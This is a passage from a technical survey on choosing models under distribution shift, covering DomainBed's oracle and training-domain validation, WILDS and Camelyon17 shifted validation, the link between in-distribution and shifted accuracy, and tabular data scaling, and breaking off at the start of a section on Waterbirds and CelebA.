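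They did show that their own ERM outperformed the best published results on four datasets, by 0.8 to 2.0 points. They suspected four causes: a larger network, stronger data augmentation (random changes to the training images, such as crops and colour shifts), careful tuning and, for Rotated MNIST, more training data. They did not include the choice between selection rules among these causes.

The published version tests two of these causes. With augmentation, replacing ResNet-18 with the larger ResNet-50 raises ERM's average over all seven datasets by 3.8 points, from 62.8% to 66.6%, compared with 2.1 points from oracle selection in the same version. The two MNIST datasets use a different network, so their results did not change, and the gain on the other five is 5.3 points. Augmentation adds 0.8 points on those five datasets with ResNet-50. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz say that their results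 do not refute earlier work, since some rival methods might also improve with a stronger implementation.

Representation Self-Challenging (RSC) discards the most active features during training, which forces the network to use others. Its inventors reported 87.8% on PACS, also with ResNet-50. In DomainBed it scored 85.2% under training-domain validation and 86.2% under oracle selection. Oracle selection therefore accounts for 1.0 of the 2.6 points between the reported score and the training-domain validation score. Chance or other differences in tuning and implementation must explain the rest, unless the inventors used the test data more freely to select their model than DomainBed's oracle does.

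### The dispute over oracle selection

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz recommend that anyone who proposes a domain generalization method also specify how to select its models. They say researchers who use oracle selection should label the results as such and state a policy that limits access to the test domain, because without a limit one could train on the test domain's labelled data.

They tried restricting the number of labelled test images instead of limiting each method to 20 queries, but the results varied too much. They also mention that a benchmark could add random noise to each accuracy it returns, which would make repeated queries less useful. This idea comes from differential privacy, a set of techniques for limiting what a published statistic reveals about individual data points.

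Even with the limit, oracle results can be too optimistic because the choice uses information that a real user would lack. More queries increase this advantage. In the published version, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeated the PACS search for ERM with 100 settings instead of 20. Oracle accuracy rose from 86.7% to 88.0%, while accuracy under training-domain validation fell from 85.5% to 85.2%. The larger search produced better models for the test domain, but training-domain validation did not select them.

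Oracle results can also be too pessimistic, because the limit rules out early stopping and restricts the search to 20 settings. In the published version, IRM's accuracy on DomainNet is 33.9% under training-domain validation but 28.0% under oracle selection. Apart from sampling error, oracle selection from all checkpoints should do at least as well as selection without test-domain data. The exclusion of earlier checkpoints is a likely reason for the gap, though the standard errors are 2.8 and 5.1 points, so it could also be due to chance.

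Another objection is that the same oracle access may help some methods more than others. By the formula given earlier, the gain from choosing the best of K runs grows with the spread of their accuracies after the shift. A method with extra settings that strongly affect its behaviour can therefore gain more than ERM, which has only general settings such as the learning rate. In the 2020 results, oracle selection raises accuracy by 3.2 points for IRM, 2.9 for GroupDRO and 1.9 for ERM.

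However, the number of settings predicts this advantage poorly. DANN has eight settings of its own but gains only 1.8 points, perhaps because 20 random draws are too few to cover so many settings well. IRM's penalty weight makes a large difference on Colored MNIST, the task built to require it, but much less elsewhere. Without that dataset, IRM gains 0.5 points while ERM gains 1.2.

*Moment Alignment* (2025), which proposes its own training method, defends oracle selection as the more realistic rule, arguing that practitioners are unlikely to deploy a model without validating it on at least a little data from the target domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz come close to this view when they remark that the easiest way to classify cartoons would be to collect a small labelled set of them.

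DomainBed's oracle set can be large. It contains a fifth of the test domain, and that fifth averages about 500 images on PACS and nearly 20,000 on DomainNet. A team with that many labelled images could also train on some of them, so the fair comparison would be with methods that do. *Moment Alignment* reports results under both training-domain validation and oracle selection, but tries 5 settings per method instead of 20 to save computing time. The smaller search weakens the oracle's advantage, but also makes a method more likely to miss a good setting.

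### Unequal gains from the test domain

In *NICO++*, Zhang, He and colleagues measured how much different methods gain when test-domain results guide the choice among seeds and epochs (passes through the training data). On VLCS, GroupDRO gained 4.9 points, ERM 3.6, and Ensemble of Averages, which averages parameters over the course of training and combines several models, 0.2. This kind of selection would therefore improve GroupDRO by 4.7 points relative to Ensemble of Averages without any change to either method. In DomainBed, ERM gained only 0.4 points from oracle selection on VLCS. DomainBed's oracle selection doesn't allow choosing among checkpoints, which probably explains much of the difference.

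Zhang and colleagues wanted a dataset on which using the test domain to select a model gains little. Their dataset, NICO++, has more than 230,000 photographs in 80 categories, with shared domains such as grass, water and dim light. On PACS, ERM's test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.82 points across three seeds and 0.96 across the last ten epochs. On NICO++, these figures were 0.10 and 0.22, and ERM's gain from using the test domain was 0.39 points, down from 2.66 on PACS. ERM's gain on DomainNet was only 0.46 points, so NICO++ was only a small improvement over that dataset. The gain also did not shrink for every method. For a method called FACT, it was 1.09 points on NICO++, about twice its gain on PACS.

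They explain the smaller spread by a bound on a model's test error:

test error ≤ training error + covariate shift + concept shift.

Covariate shift is a change in the inputs, and concept shift is a change in the rule that links inputs to labels. Zhang and colleagues estimated a concept shift of 0.15 for NICO++ and 0.43 for PACS. They argue that strong concept shift makes test accuracy unstable.

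The estimate for PACS is surprising because Ye and colleagues found a correlation shift of 0.00 for the same dataset, and a dog has the same label in a cartoon as in a photograph. The difference probably comes from the estimation method. Zhang and colleagues used a model trained on each domain to represent its labelling rule, so a photograph-trained model's mistakes on cartoons would count as a change in the rule. NICO++ may have low concept shift by this measure partly because models generalize well between its domains. The measured stability is useful either way, but the explanation for it is less certain.

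### More than one test domain

DomainBed searches for new settings for each test domain, so oracle selection can choose settings that suit that domain alone. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether oracle selection gains less when the same settings must be used for several test domains. They divided the six domains of DomainNet into two groups of three, trained on one group and tested on the other, and did the same with six domains of NICO++. The table shows the average gain of oracle selection over training-domain validation, in points.

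| Test domains | Chosen for one domain | Chosen for two | Chosen for three |
|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet: quick drawings, photographs, sketches | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| DomainNet: clip art, infographics, paintings | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| NICO++: grass, outdoor, water | 1.26 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| NICO++: autumn, rock, dim light | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.10 |

Using three test domains reduced the gain, but more than half of it remained in three of the four groups. This remedy also requires datasets with many domains, and PACS, VLCS, Office-Home and Terra Incognita have only four each.

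Yu and colleagues also point out that test data can influence a study even if it uses only training-domain validation. Researchers can adjust the range of settings to search after seeing test results, then run the official procedure within that range, and every selected model would look legitimate. DomainBed's code cannot prevent this, because users may narrow the search to save computing time.

A hyperparameter's search range matters a great deal even when nobody misuses it. Yu and colleagues lowered the range for MMD's penalty weight because training otherwise failed to reduce the loss. With the new range and a different pretrained network, MMD reached 39.3% on DomainNet, compared with 23.4% in DomainBed's published version. That 15.9-point gain alone raises an average over seven datasets by more than 2 points.

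### Leakage through pretraining

ResNet-50 is usually pretrained on ImageNet's labelled photographs, and several DomainBed test domains consist of similar photographs. Yu and colleagues call this another leak of test information. To measure it, they compared fine-tuning, which trains the whole network, with linear probing, which trains only the last layer. Linear probing was slightly more accurate on Office-Home, at 67.9% against 65.5%. On the sketches of PACS, which look little like ImageNet photographs, linear probing reached only 45.9%, against 77.1% for fine-tuning.

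The advantage of linear probing disappeared when the network had learned from unlabeled images (self-supervised pretraining). With one such network, linear probing scored 43.4% on Office-Home and fine-tuning scored 57.3%. Yu and colleagues therefore recommend using self-supervised pretraining or no pretraining when comparing domain generalization methods.

They re-ranked ten methods using self-supervised networks and, where the dataset had enough domains, two test domains at a time. RSC rose from seventh place to second. Fishr and SagNet, previously third and fourth, fell to eighth and ninth with a ResNet-50. SWAD, which averages the parameters of many checkpoints instead of choosing one, stayed first.

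These changes do not show what selection contributed, because Yu and colleagues changed the pretraining, the number of test domains and the size of the search at the same time. Some are also too small to matter. With ViT-B/16, another type of network, the methods from second to seventh place all scored between 71.6% and 72.0%. Comparing whole rankings gives better evidence for their recommendation. The ranking of methods trained from scratch had a correlation of 0.26 with the ranking under the usual labelled pretraining, and of 0.58 and 0.60 with the two rankings under self-supervised pretraining.

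Newer methods often start from CLIP, a model trained on hundreds of millions of captioned images. CLIP represents images and texts as vectors in the same space, so the similarity between a picture and a phrase such as "a photo of a dog" can measure how well CLIP already recognizes the picture. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) calculated this similarity, or alignment score, for the images in five DomainBed datasets before any fine-tuning. The score predicted accuracy after fine-tuning much better than the presence of a similar picture in the pretraining data did. Accuracy could be almost zero for images with low scores and was nearly perfect for those with high scores.

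Teterwak and colleagues then split the datasets by this score. On well-aligned images, recent methods sometimes did better than a model trained on the test domain itself. On poorly aligned images, every method they tested did badly, and the recent method CLIPood was slightly worse than a combination of two older ones. The improvement in average scores therefore did not extend to images that CLIP had not already learned to recognize. Using a fair selection rule would not have revealed this, because the average combines both kinds of image.

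### Re-runs and current practice

Training-domain validation remains in use in 2026. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) keeps the checkpoint with the highest average accuracy on held-out training-domain images, without using the test domain. The paper calls its protocol "leave-one-domain-out", meaning that each domain takes a turn as the test domain. A selection rule has the same name, so it is easy to misread which rule a paper used.

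*Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) also selects only on training domains, but it trains each setting with three seeds and chooses the setting with the best mean validation accuracy. It then reports that setting's test accuracy across the three seeds. DomainBed instead averages the test accuracies of the winners of three separate searches, which may have different settings. The newer procedure is closer to what a team would do before deployment, but its error bars omit the variation between searches.

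Liu, Li and colleagues (September 2026) studied ties between checkpoints in a re-run of DomainBed, reported in *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization*. They trained 540 models using five methods on PACS, Office-Home and Terra Incognita, and saved 51 checkpoints from each run. They counted a checkpoint as eligible if its training-domain validation accuracy was within half a point of the run's best. In 391 of the 540 runs, more than one checkpoint qualified.

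They chose the eligible checkpoint whose predicted probabilities were most reliable on held-out training-domain data. They measured reliability by negative log-likelihood, which penalizes a model for giving the correct label a low probability, and by calibration error, which measures how far the model's confidence differs from its accuracy.

The accuracy requirement was essential. When Liu and colleagues chose by calibration error alone on Office-Home, they selected the checkpoint saved before training began about 95% of the time. That checkpoint guesses among 65 classes with very low confidence, which matches its accuracy of about 2%.

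On the 360 Office-Home and Terra Incognita runs, the combined rule slightly improved the reliability of probabilities in the test domain. Mean test accuracy rose by 0.21 points, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to +0.50, so the rule may have made no difference to accuracy. Liu and colleagues had fixed the half-point margin on PACS beforehand, but not exactly how to combine the two reliability measures, and they describe comparisons between the combinations as exploratory. Some individual runs changed by more than the average, and in 76 of all 540 runs the new choice lost at least one point of test accuracy.

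Liu and colleagues also prove that no rule based only on training-domain data can always find the most accurate checkpoint. Suppose two checkpoints give different answers for some image. One possible test domain consists entirely of copies of that image labeled with the first checkpoint's prediction, and another consists of copies labeled with the second's. The training-domain data are the same in both cases, so a rule that uses only those data cannot choose correctly in both. The proof uses extreme test domains and doesn't exclude a rule that works well for the shifts that hospitals or wildlife cameras produce. But any such rule needs an assumption about those shifts that the training-domain data cannot confirm.

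## Camelyon17, WILDS and tabular data: validating on a separate shifted source

Separate shifted validation scores runs on a domain used for neither training nor testing. It is the only one of the four selection rules that DomainBed did not test. In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) made it the standard rule for their benchmark of ten datasets with distribution shifts that occur in practice, and found that it did as well as in-distribution validation or better. In DomainBed, by contrast, leave-one-domain-out validation did worse than training-domain validation.

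### Five hospitals

Camelyon17 is the WILDS dataset on which the choice of run matters most. It contains about 456,000 small square images, called patches, cut from 50 microscope slides of lymph node tissue, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals. The model must decide whether the centre of a patch contains tumour tissue. Half of the patches do, so guessing scores 50%. The hospitals differ mainly in how they stain and scan the tissue.

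| Part of the data | Source | Slides | Patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Hospitals 1–3 | 30 | 302,436 |
| In-distribution validation | Hospitals 1–3 | The same 30 | 33,560 |
| Shifted validation | Hospital 4 | 10 | 34,904 |
| Test | Hospital 5 | 10 | 85,054 |

The in-distribution validation patches come from the same slides as the training patches, so they are probably easier than patches from a new patient at the same hospitals would be. For the test, Koh and colleagues picked hospital 5, whose patches looked most distinctive, so hospital 4 may not resemble it even though both are new to the model. Hospital 4's 34,904 patches come from ten slides, and taking more patches from those slides would still sample only one hospital.

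Koh and colleagues trained DenseNet-121, a 121-layer image network, with nine combinations of learning rate and weight penalty. For each combination they kept the epoch with the highest accuracy at hospital 4, then chose the combination whose kept epoch scored highest there. Over ten seeds, the resulting models averaged 93.2% on the in-distribution validation patches, 84.9% at hospital 4 and 70.3% at hospital 5.

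At hospital 5, accuracy had a standard deviation of 6.4 points across seeds. By the formula for the gain from selection, using a perfect score to choose among ten such runs would raise accuracy there by almost 10 points. Accuracy at hospital 4 is far from a perfect score, and it varied much less across seeds, partly because Koh and colleagues had already used it to pick each run's best epoch. They concluded that some runs do well at all the hospitals, but that the training and validation data do not reliably identify them.

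### Six datasets, two validation sets

To compare the selection rules, Koh and colleagues also tuned ERM on in-distribution validation data. The table gives the selected models' test scores on the six datasets used for this comparison.

| Dataset and task | New in the test data | Score | In-distribution validation | Shifted validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17, tumours | Hospital | Accuracy | 65.8 | 70.3 |
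| iWildCam, animal species | Cameras | Average F1 over species | 29.8 | 31.0 |
| FMoW, land use from satellites | Later years | Accuracy in the worst region | 31.9 | 32.8 |
| PovertyMap, household wealth | Countries | Correlation with surveys | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Amazon, star ratings | Reviewers | Accuracy for the 10th-percentile reviewer | 53.8 | 53.8 |
| Py150, code completion | Code repositories | Accuracy on method and class names | 67.9 | 67.9 |

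(F1 combines the share of a species' photographs that the model finds with the share of its identifications that are right. PovertyMap uses the lower of the correlations for urban and rural areas.)

Shifted validation helped on three datasets and made no difference on the other three. The gains are uncertain, so the evidence that it did no harm on these datasets is stronger than the evidence that it helped. If both Camelyon17 averages come from ten runs, the 4.5-point difference between them has a standard error of about 2.5. The gains on iWildCam and FMoW come from three seeds each and are also smaller than two standard errors. For FMoW, the main results in *WILDS* give 32.3 instead of 32.8, which would reduce the gain to 0.4.

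The Camelyon17 results also show what D'Amour and colleagues described as underspecification, with runs that nearly tied in distribution but differed under shift. Models chosen by in-distribution validation scored 98.7% in distribution, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points across seeds. Their accuracy at hospital 5 had a standard deviation of 4.9 points.

Koh and colleagues nevertheless reported that, on most WILDS datasets, accuracy varied about as much in distribution as after the shift. They suggested that using several training domains and a shifted validation set might have reduced underspecification. On Camelyon17, however, the two standard deviations are similar because shifted validation sometimes picked models that were worse at the training hospitals, which raised the in-distribution standard deviation from 0.1 to 5.2 points. The standard deviation at hospital 5 was also higher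 with shifted validation, at 6.4 points instead of 4.9.

### Why DomainBed pointed the other way

Koh and colleagues suggest that their result may differ from DomainBed's because WILDS has more domains, because DomainBed's domains differ more from each other, or because the procedures differ. They did not test these explanations, but their results provide some evidence for judging them.

The number of domains does not explain the gains from shifted validation within WILDS. The largest gain came on Camelyon17, which has five hospitals, while there was no gain on Py150, which has 8,421 code repositories, or Amazon, which has thousands of reviewers. When there are thousands of domains, a random split gives the training, validation and test sets similar mixes of them. Shifted validation should then be a good guide, which could explain why it did no harm, but in-distribution validation may work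 just as well.

Similarity between domains could plausibly explain the iWildCam result. Koh and colleagues randomly assigned 243 cameras to training, 32 to validation and 48 to testing, so the validation cameras are representative of the test cameras. In PACS, validating on cartoons may reveal little about how a model will perform on sketches. But similarity cannot explain the gain on Camelyon17, because the test hospital was unlike the others.

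The most important difference is probably procedural. Leave-one-domain-out validation ends by training a new, unvalidated model, whereas the WILDS procedure validates the same run it tests and can also use the validation scores to select that run's epoch.

The WILDS comparison also doesn't account for the training data lost by reserving a hospital for validation. It applies both rules to models trained on hospitals 1–3, but a team that relied on in-distribution validation could train on hospital 4's slides as well. DomainBed does account for this loss, because its training-domain validation uses every available domain for training. The two benchmarks' results can both be right because DomainBed compares ways to use a fixed collection of domains, whereas WILDS compares scores for choosing a model once a team has reserved one domain for validation.

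Another experiment in *WILDS* suggests that saving shifted data for validation instead of training on it could mean missing a considerable gain in accuracy. Koh and colleagues moved one of the ten slides from hospital 5 into the training set and tested on the other nine. Accuracy rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, a much larger gain than the 4.5 points from changing the validation data. A slide from hospital 4 would probably help less, since the model has to recognize tumours at hospital 5. But a hospital with only one labelled slide of its own may do better to train on it than to save it for choosing among runs.

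### When the validation hospital ranks methods in the wrong order

The choice of validation hospital can also affect which training method looks best. Koh and colleagues compared ERM with three DomainBed methods, again using hospital 4 for early stopping and tuning.

| Method | In-distribution validation | Hospital 4 | Hospital 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 93.2 | 84.9 | 70.3 |
| GroupDRO | 93.7 | 85.5 | 68.4 |
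| IRM | 91.6 | 86.2 | 64.2 |
| CORAL | 95.4 | 86.2 | 59.5 |

Apart from the tie between IRM and CORAL, the methods rank in reverse order at hospitals 4 and 5. CORAL leads ERM by 1.3 points at hospital 4, or about 1.2 standard errors, so the difference could be chance. ERM leads CORAL by 10.8 points at hospital 5, or more than three standard errors. A researcher who chose CORAL over ERM because of its small lead at hospital 4 would have lost 10.8 points at hospital 5. In-distribution validation would also have favored CORAL over ERM.

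On iWildCam, the validation cameras were a much better guide to how methods ranked on the test cameras. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.9 across these four methods and a version of ERM that gives every species equal weight. In-distribution validation ranked the five methods in the same order as the validation cameras did, so its rank correlation with the test cameras was also 0.9.

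Validating on a separate shifted source assumes that models which do well at one new source also do well at another. This assumption is therefore reasonable for randomly assigned cameras but doubtful for these hospitals. Four methods are too few to establish a general reversal between hospitals 4 and 5, but they show that performance on a shifted validation set can be a poor predictor of performance at another new source.

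### The case for in-distribution validation

Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) argue in *Predicting is not Understanding* that in-distribution accuracy cannot justify choosing a model for shifted data without a further assumption. They consider the largest set of models that all have low in-distribution error but disagree with each other on almost every shifted input, and they measure underspecification as this set's share of the whole space of models. The definition illustrates the problem, but taken literally it fails for yes-or-no tasks. Of any three models, two must give the same answer to a given input, so the set can contain at most two models.

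In-distribution validation would be justified if shifted accuracy rose steadily with in-distribution accuracy. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Accuracy on the Line* with more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks. They plotted each model's accuracy on shifted data against its in-distribution accuracy, after converting both with the probit function Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. On many datasets, the points fell almost exactly on a straight line. The table gives R², the share of the variation in converted shifted accuracy that the line accounts for.

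| Training data | Shifted data | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a newly collected test set | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, a newly collected test set | 0.996 |
| FMoW | Later years, worst region | 0.984 |
| iWildCam, pretrained models | New cameras | 0.881 |
| iWildCam, models trained from scratch | New cameras | 0.536 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same test images with random noise | 0.44 |

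The line usually lay below the diagonal, which means that models lost accuracy after the shift. But it sloped upward, so their ranking stayed the same. Miller and colleagues conclude that where this relationship holds, a team can choose the best model for the shifted data by choosing the best one in distribution. They also expect a team that finds such a line for one shift to find one for similar shifts.

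Their explanation uses a simple case. Suppose there are two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and the inputs in each class have a normal distribution with mean yμ and standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights θ then has accuracy

Φ( θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖) ).

Now let the shift replace μ by αμ + βΔ and σ by γσ, where Δ is a random direction. The converted accuracy becomes

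(α/γ) × θ·μ/(σ‖θ‖) + (β/(γσ)) × θ·Δ/‖θ‖.

The first term is the old converted accuracy times a constant. The second term is small when the inputs have many dimensions, because a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any fixed θ. For example, if α/γ is 0.7, a classifier with 95% accuracy falls to about 87.5% and one with 90% falls to about 81.5%, so their order stays the same.

The argument holds only if the shift is unrelated to the features the classifiers rely on. If the shift changes those features, as the change of colours does in Colored MNIST, the second term can be large and differ between classifiers. A change in how the inputs vary can also weaken the linear trend. R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93 when Miller and colleagues replaced independent noise with noise that had the same correlations between pixels as CIFAR-10 images.

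Camelyon17 was one of their exceptions. Among models with 95% accuracy in distribution, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95%. The wide spread remained when they averaged each type of model over ten training runs, so random seeds alone do not explain it. Strong data augmentation reduced the spread but did not remove it, and pretraining on ImageNet did not strengthen the correlation between the two accuracies.

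Part of the spread may come from the test data. Patches from one slide look alike, so a model that handles a slide's staining poorly can get thousands of them wrong. Miller and colleagues simulated this similarity with CIFAR-10 by building datasets from many altered copies of a few images. Doing this to the test set increased the variation between models much more than doing it to the training set. The 85,054 test patches may therefore measure a model's accuracy at hospital 5 far less precisely than the same number of independent patches would.

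On the three WILDS datasets that appear in both studies, shifted validation gained more where the line was weaker. The gain was smallest on FMoW, where the line is almost exact, slightly larger on iWildCam with pretrained models, and largest on Camelyon17, where there is no line. The agreement between the studies is only rough, because the scores are not on a common scale and the gains are uncertain.

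Even a close linear fit between in-distribution and shifted accuracy is of limited use for choosing among runs with tied in-distribution accuracy. When the candidates range from nearest neighbours to modern networks, the fit mostly reflects large differences between models. Suppose that shifted accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 points across such a collection and that R² is 0.984. Among models with identical in-distribution accuracy, shifted accuracy would still have a standard deviation of about 1.3 points (10 × √0.016), apart from sampling error. In-distribution validation would reject the weak models but could not choose among good models that tie.

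### When higher in-distribution accuracy means lower shifted accuracy

Miller and colleagues found no clear relationship between in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy on Camelyon17. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) examined the dataset more closely in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* and found that ID accuracy could rise while OOD accuracy fell.

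They started from ten DenseNet networks that Koh and colleagues had trained with different seeds. In each network, they froze every layer except the last, which turns the network's features into an answer, and retrained that layer from random initial values. They did this with ten seeds per network and every training length from 1 to 10 epochs, which produced 1,000 classifiers.

These classifiers differed little in distribution, so Teney and colleagues also used a method that forces models to differ. It trains 24 last layers together and minimizes

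classification loss + λ Σ_x Σ_{i<j} ∇g_i(h) · ∇g_j(h).

Here h is the network's features for image x, and g_i is layer i's highest class score. The gradient ∇g_i describes how this score responds to small changes in the features. The product of two layers' gradients is large when their scores respond to the same changes, so the penalty pushes the layers towards different features. Teney and colleagues set λ to 10 because this gave a wide range of in-distribution accuracies. The method produced another 24,000 classifiers.

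What they found depends on how the candidates differ:

- Between the ten original networks, accuracy at hospital 5 varied widely although in-distribution accuracy was similar. In-distribution validation is of almost no use for this choice.
- Retraining the last layer with another seed changed little.
- Longer training of the last layer tended to raise in-distribution accuracy slightly and to lower accuracy at the new hospital. In-distribution validation would therefore tend to choose too many epochs.
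- Among the classifiers that the penalty had forced apart, shifted accuracy often rose with in-distribution accuracy up to a peak and then fell.

The correlation r between the two accuracies can therefore be positive, near zero or negative on the same dataset, depending on which candidates a team compares. Teney and colleagues report that the decline with longer training appeared for nearly all the original networks. They also plotted accuracy at hospital 4, including in the close-up plots they offer as confirmation, so the pattern does not seem to be limited to the most distinctive hospital.

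The evidence is limited to plots, without estimated correlations, and the decline among ordinarily trained classifiers covers a narrow range of in-distribution accuracy. The decline is much clearer in classifiers that few teams would have among their candidates. Teney and colleagues changed only the last layer in this experiment and say that someone should repeat it with whole networks.

### How a useful feature becomes harmful

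Teney and colleagues also show that the conflict can arise in linear regression. Their model has stable features, whose relation to the target never changes, and spurious features, which are noisy copies of the target. The amount of noise depends on the domain.

In the simplest version, the target is y = x₁ + e, where the noise e has variance 1. Predicting y from x₁ alone gives a mean squared error of 1 in every domain. A second feature is x₂ = y + an, where n is independent noise of variance 1 and a is 1 in the training domain. The best prediction there is the average of x₁ and x₂. Its mean squared error in any domain is (1 + a²)/4, which is 0.5 in the training domain. If a rises to 3 in a new domain, the error becomes 2.5. Using x₂ therefore halves the error in distribution but makes it two and a half times as large after the shift.

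Unlike colour in Colored MNIST, the second feature is still correlated with the label in the same direction after the shift, but it is less reliable and the model gives it too much weight. Using it still lowers the error in the new domain as long as a stays below √3 (about 1.7). In-distribution validation therefore leads to the right choice when the shift is mild and the wrong one when it is larger, and the training data are the same in both cases.

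### How common is the conflict?

In five further experiments, Teney and colleagues used ordinary training methods with ten seeds each and recorded accuracy after every epoch. They report inverse patterns on four of the five datasets, though their strength varies greatly.

| Dataset | Shift or shifted score | Relation to in-distribution accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Subject categories of arXiv abstracts | Another time period | Clear conflict |
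| Waterbirds, bird types on two kinds of background | Worst-group accuracy | Clear conflict |
| CivilComments, toxic comments | Worst-group accuracy | Conflict when training the whole network, minimal when training only the last layer |
| Yearbook, portraits labelled by sex | Another time period | Mostly positive, slight conflict among the best models |
| Hospital readmissions | Another time period | Mostly positive |

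Waterbirds is an artificial dataset in which the link between bird and background reverses, so a conflict there is expected. The CivilComments metric is performance on the worst subgroup rather than on a new source. The abstracts are therefore the strongest additional case of a natural shift to new data. Even there, some of the conflict may come from changes in how common each subject is. The training methods included class balancing, which can lower accuracy on the old mix of subjects and raise it on a new one without changing the features the model uses.

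Teney and colleagues also found inverse patterns in earlier papers that had not emphasized them. In one paper, higher in-distribution accuracy went with lower shifted accuracy on three benchmarks of natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In the same paper, the two accuracies were positively correlated on question answering, where the shifts were milder. This fits Teney and colleagues' view that the conflict becomes more likely as the shift grows, though they do not claim to know how often it occurs.

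Teney and colleagues' best-known conclusion is that, where in-distribution and shifted performance conflict, studies that select models by in-distribution performance "will necessarily miss the best-performing models". This is true almost by definition, since the best models after the shift then have lower in-distribution scores. A team that selects this way may lose a fraction of a point on the yearbook portraits and much more on Camelyon17. To find the better model, the team needs some other information about the shift, and Teney and colleagues recommend tracking accuracy on several distributions.

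The conclusion applies more strongly to research that compares training methods. Teney and colleagues cite a benchmark whose creators tuned every method for in-distribution performance, reached accuracies of 98–99%, and reported no correlation with accuracy on other distributions. Such a study has little chance of detecting a correlation when the selected models all have nearly the same in-distribution accuracy. Training-domain validation in DomainBed has a similar limitation, because it doesn't count a method's gains on shifted data when they come with some loss of in-distribution accuracy, as IRM's did on Colored MNIST.

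Teney and colleagues disagree with Miller and colleagues less than the titles of the two papers suggest, because Miller and colleagues had already listed Camelyon17 as an exception. Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed inverse patterns because they compared too few kinds of model and trained them all for the same number of epochs. This explanation fits a 2022 study by Wenzel and colleagues, who found only a vertical band of points on Camelyon17. Teney and colleagues reproduced that band by keeping only their 10-epoch classifiers and plotting all ten networks together. But Miller and colleagues tested networks after every epoch on CIFAR-10 and FMoW and found that they stayed on the line throughout training, so the sampling that Teney and colleagues criticize does not explain the positive relationship on those datasets.

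### Tables with millions of rows

Teney and colleagues doubted that more training data would reduce the conflict, because further examples from a biased source have the same bias. Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko (2026), in *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML*, provide evidence from tabular data, where each example is a row of numbers and categories. For each task, they kept the features and evaluation sets fixed and repeatedly doubled the training set, from 10,000 rows to as many as ten million.

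Their eight tasks concern cooking times, delivery times, map routing, weather, market movements, flight delays, bank fraud and the relevance of search results. In seven of them, the validation data come from a later period than the training data, and the test data come from an even later period. For flight delays, they trained on data from 2016–2022, validated on 2023 and tested on 2024. They also set aside rows from the training period as in-distribution validation and test sets of the same size.

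They compared the two kinds of validation data for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are simple neural networks, and for LightGBM, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees. For both, they used the validation data to choose hyperparameters and decide when to stop training.

Up to about one million training rows, in-distribution and shifted performance mostly improved together, so the choice of validation data made little difference. Above that size, performance on the later test data generally stayed level or improved with shifted validation as the training set grew, but with in-distribution validation, more data improved performance on the old period and worsened it on the new one for several tasks. The decline was larger for MLPs, while LightGBM mostly gained less from the additional data or got slightly worse.

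A separate experiment on model size suggests why. Rubachev and colleagues trained MLPs in 11 widths, from about ten thousand to ten million parameters, with 100 combinations of learning rate and weight penalty for each width. They evaluated every model 100 times during training, giving 110,000 candidates for each task and training size. In-distribution validation favoured larger networks, and did so more strongly as the training set grew. On the shifted data, increasing network size beyond a moderate level brought little or no consistent benefit, though more training rows still helped.

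A likely explanation is that a large network trained on millions of rows can learn fine patterns in the training period that do not last. Rubachev and colleagues compare their result to earlier work by Sanyal and colleagues, who showed that when there is label noise and irrelevant features, more data can improve in-distribution accuracy while reducing accuracy elsewhere. As the training set grows, r falls. A team with ten million rows can measure in-distribution performance very precisely and still choose a worse model than it would have with a smaller but more recent validation set.

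These results support validating on data that resemble the test data, but not on shifted data in general. A validation year between the training years and the test year has probably undergone some of the same changes as the test year. This reasoning does not apply to Camelyon17, because hospital 4 does not fall between the training hospitals (1–3) and the test hospital (5) in the same way. The resemblance is even closer in the search task, where Rubachev and colleagues took the validation and test queries from the same official test partition, so the procedure amounts to oracle selection with different queries.

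As in WILDS, holding out recent rows for validation leaves less recent data for training. The study offers indirect evidence on this tradeoff from tabular foundation models, which are pretrained networks that take a new task's labelled rows as input, called the context, and predict further rows without further training. Users commonly add the validation rows to the context, since these models have no built-in way to use them for selection. Rubachev and colleagues found that this improved performance on the shifted test data. Under the stronger shifts, however, performance still declined as the number of older rows grew, perhaps because the recent rows made up a shrinking share of the context. MLPs selected on recent rows generally held steady or improved under such shifts. This comparison does not isolate the value of selection, because the two approaches also use different kinds of model.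 A direct test would train the same MLPs with and without the recent rows.

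## Waterbirds and CelebA: validation data labelled by group

Some shifts change only how common each subgroup is, without introducing a new hospital, camera or year. If a team knows which subgroup each validation example belongs to, it can choose the run with the highest worst-group accuracy instead of the highest average.

### Rare combinations

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced Waterbirds, a dataset of birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto new backgrounds. The model must tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of each type appear on the matching background. There are 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land.

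CelebA's photographs already contained a correlation between gender and blond hair. The model must recognize blond hair, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. It can therefore gain accuracy by treating a male face as evidence against blond hair.

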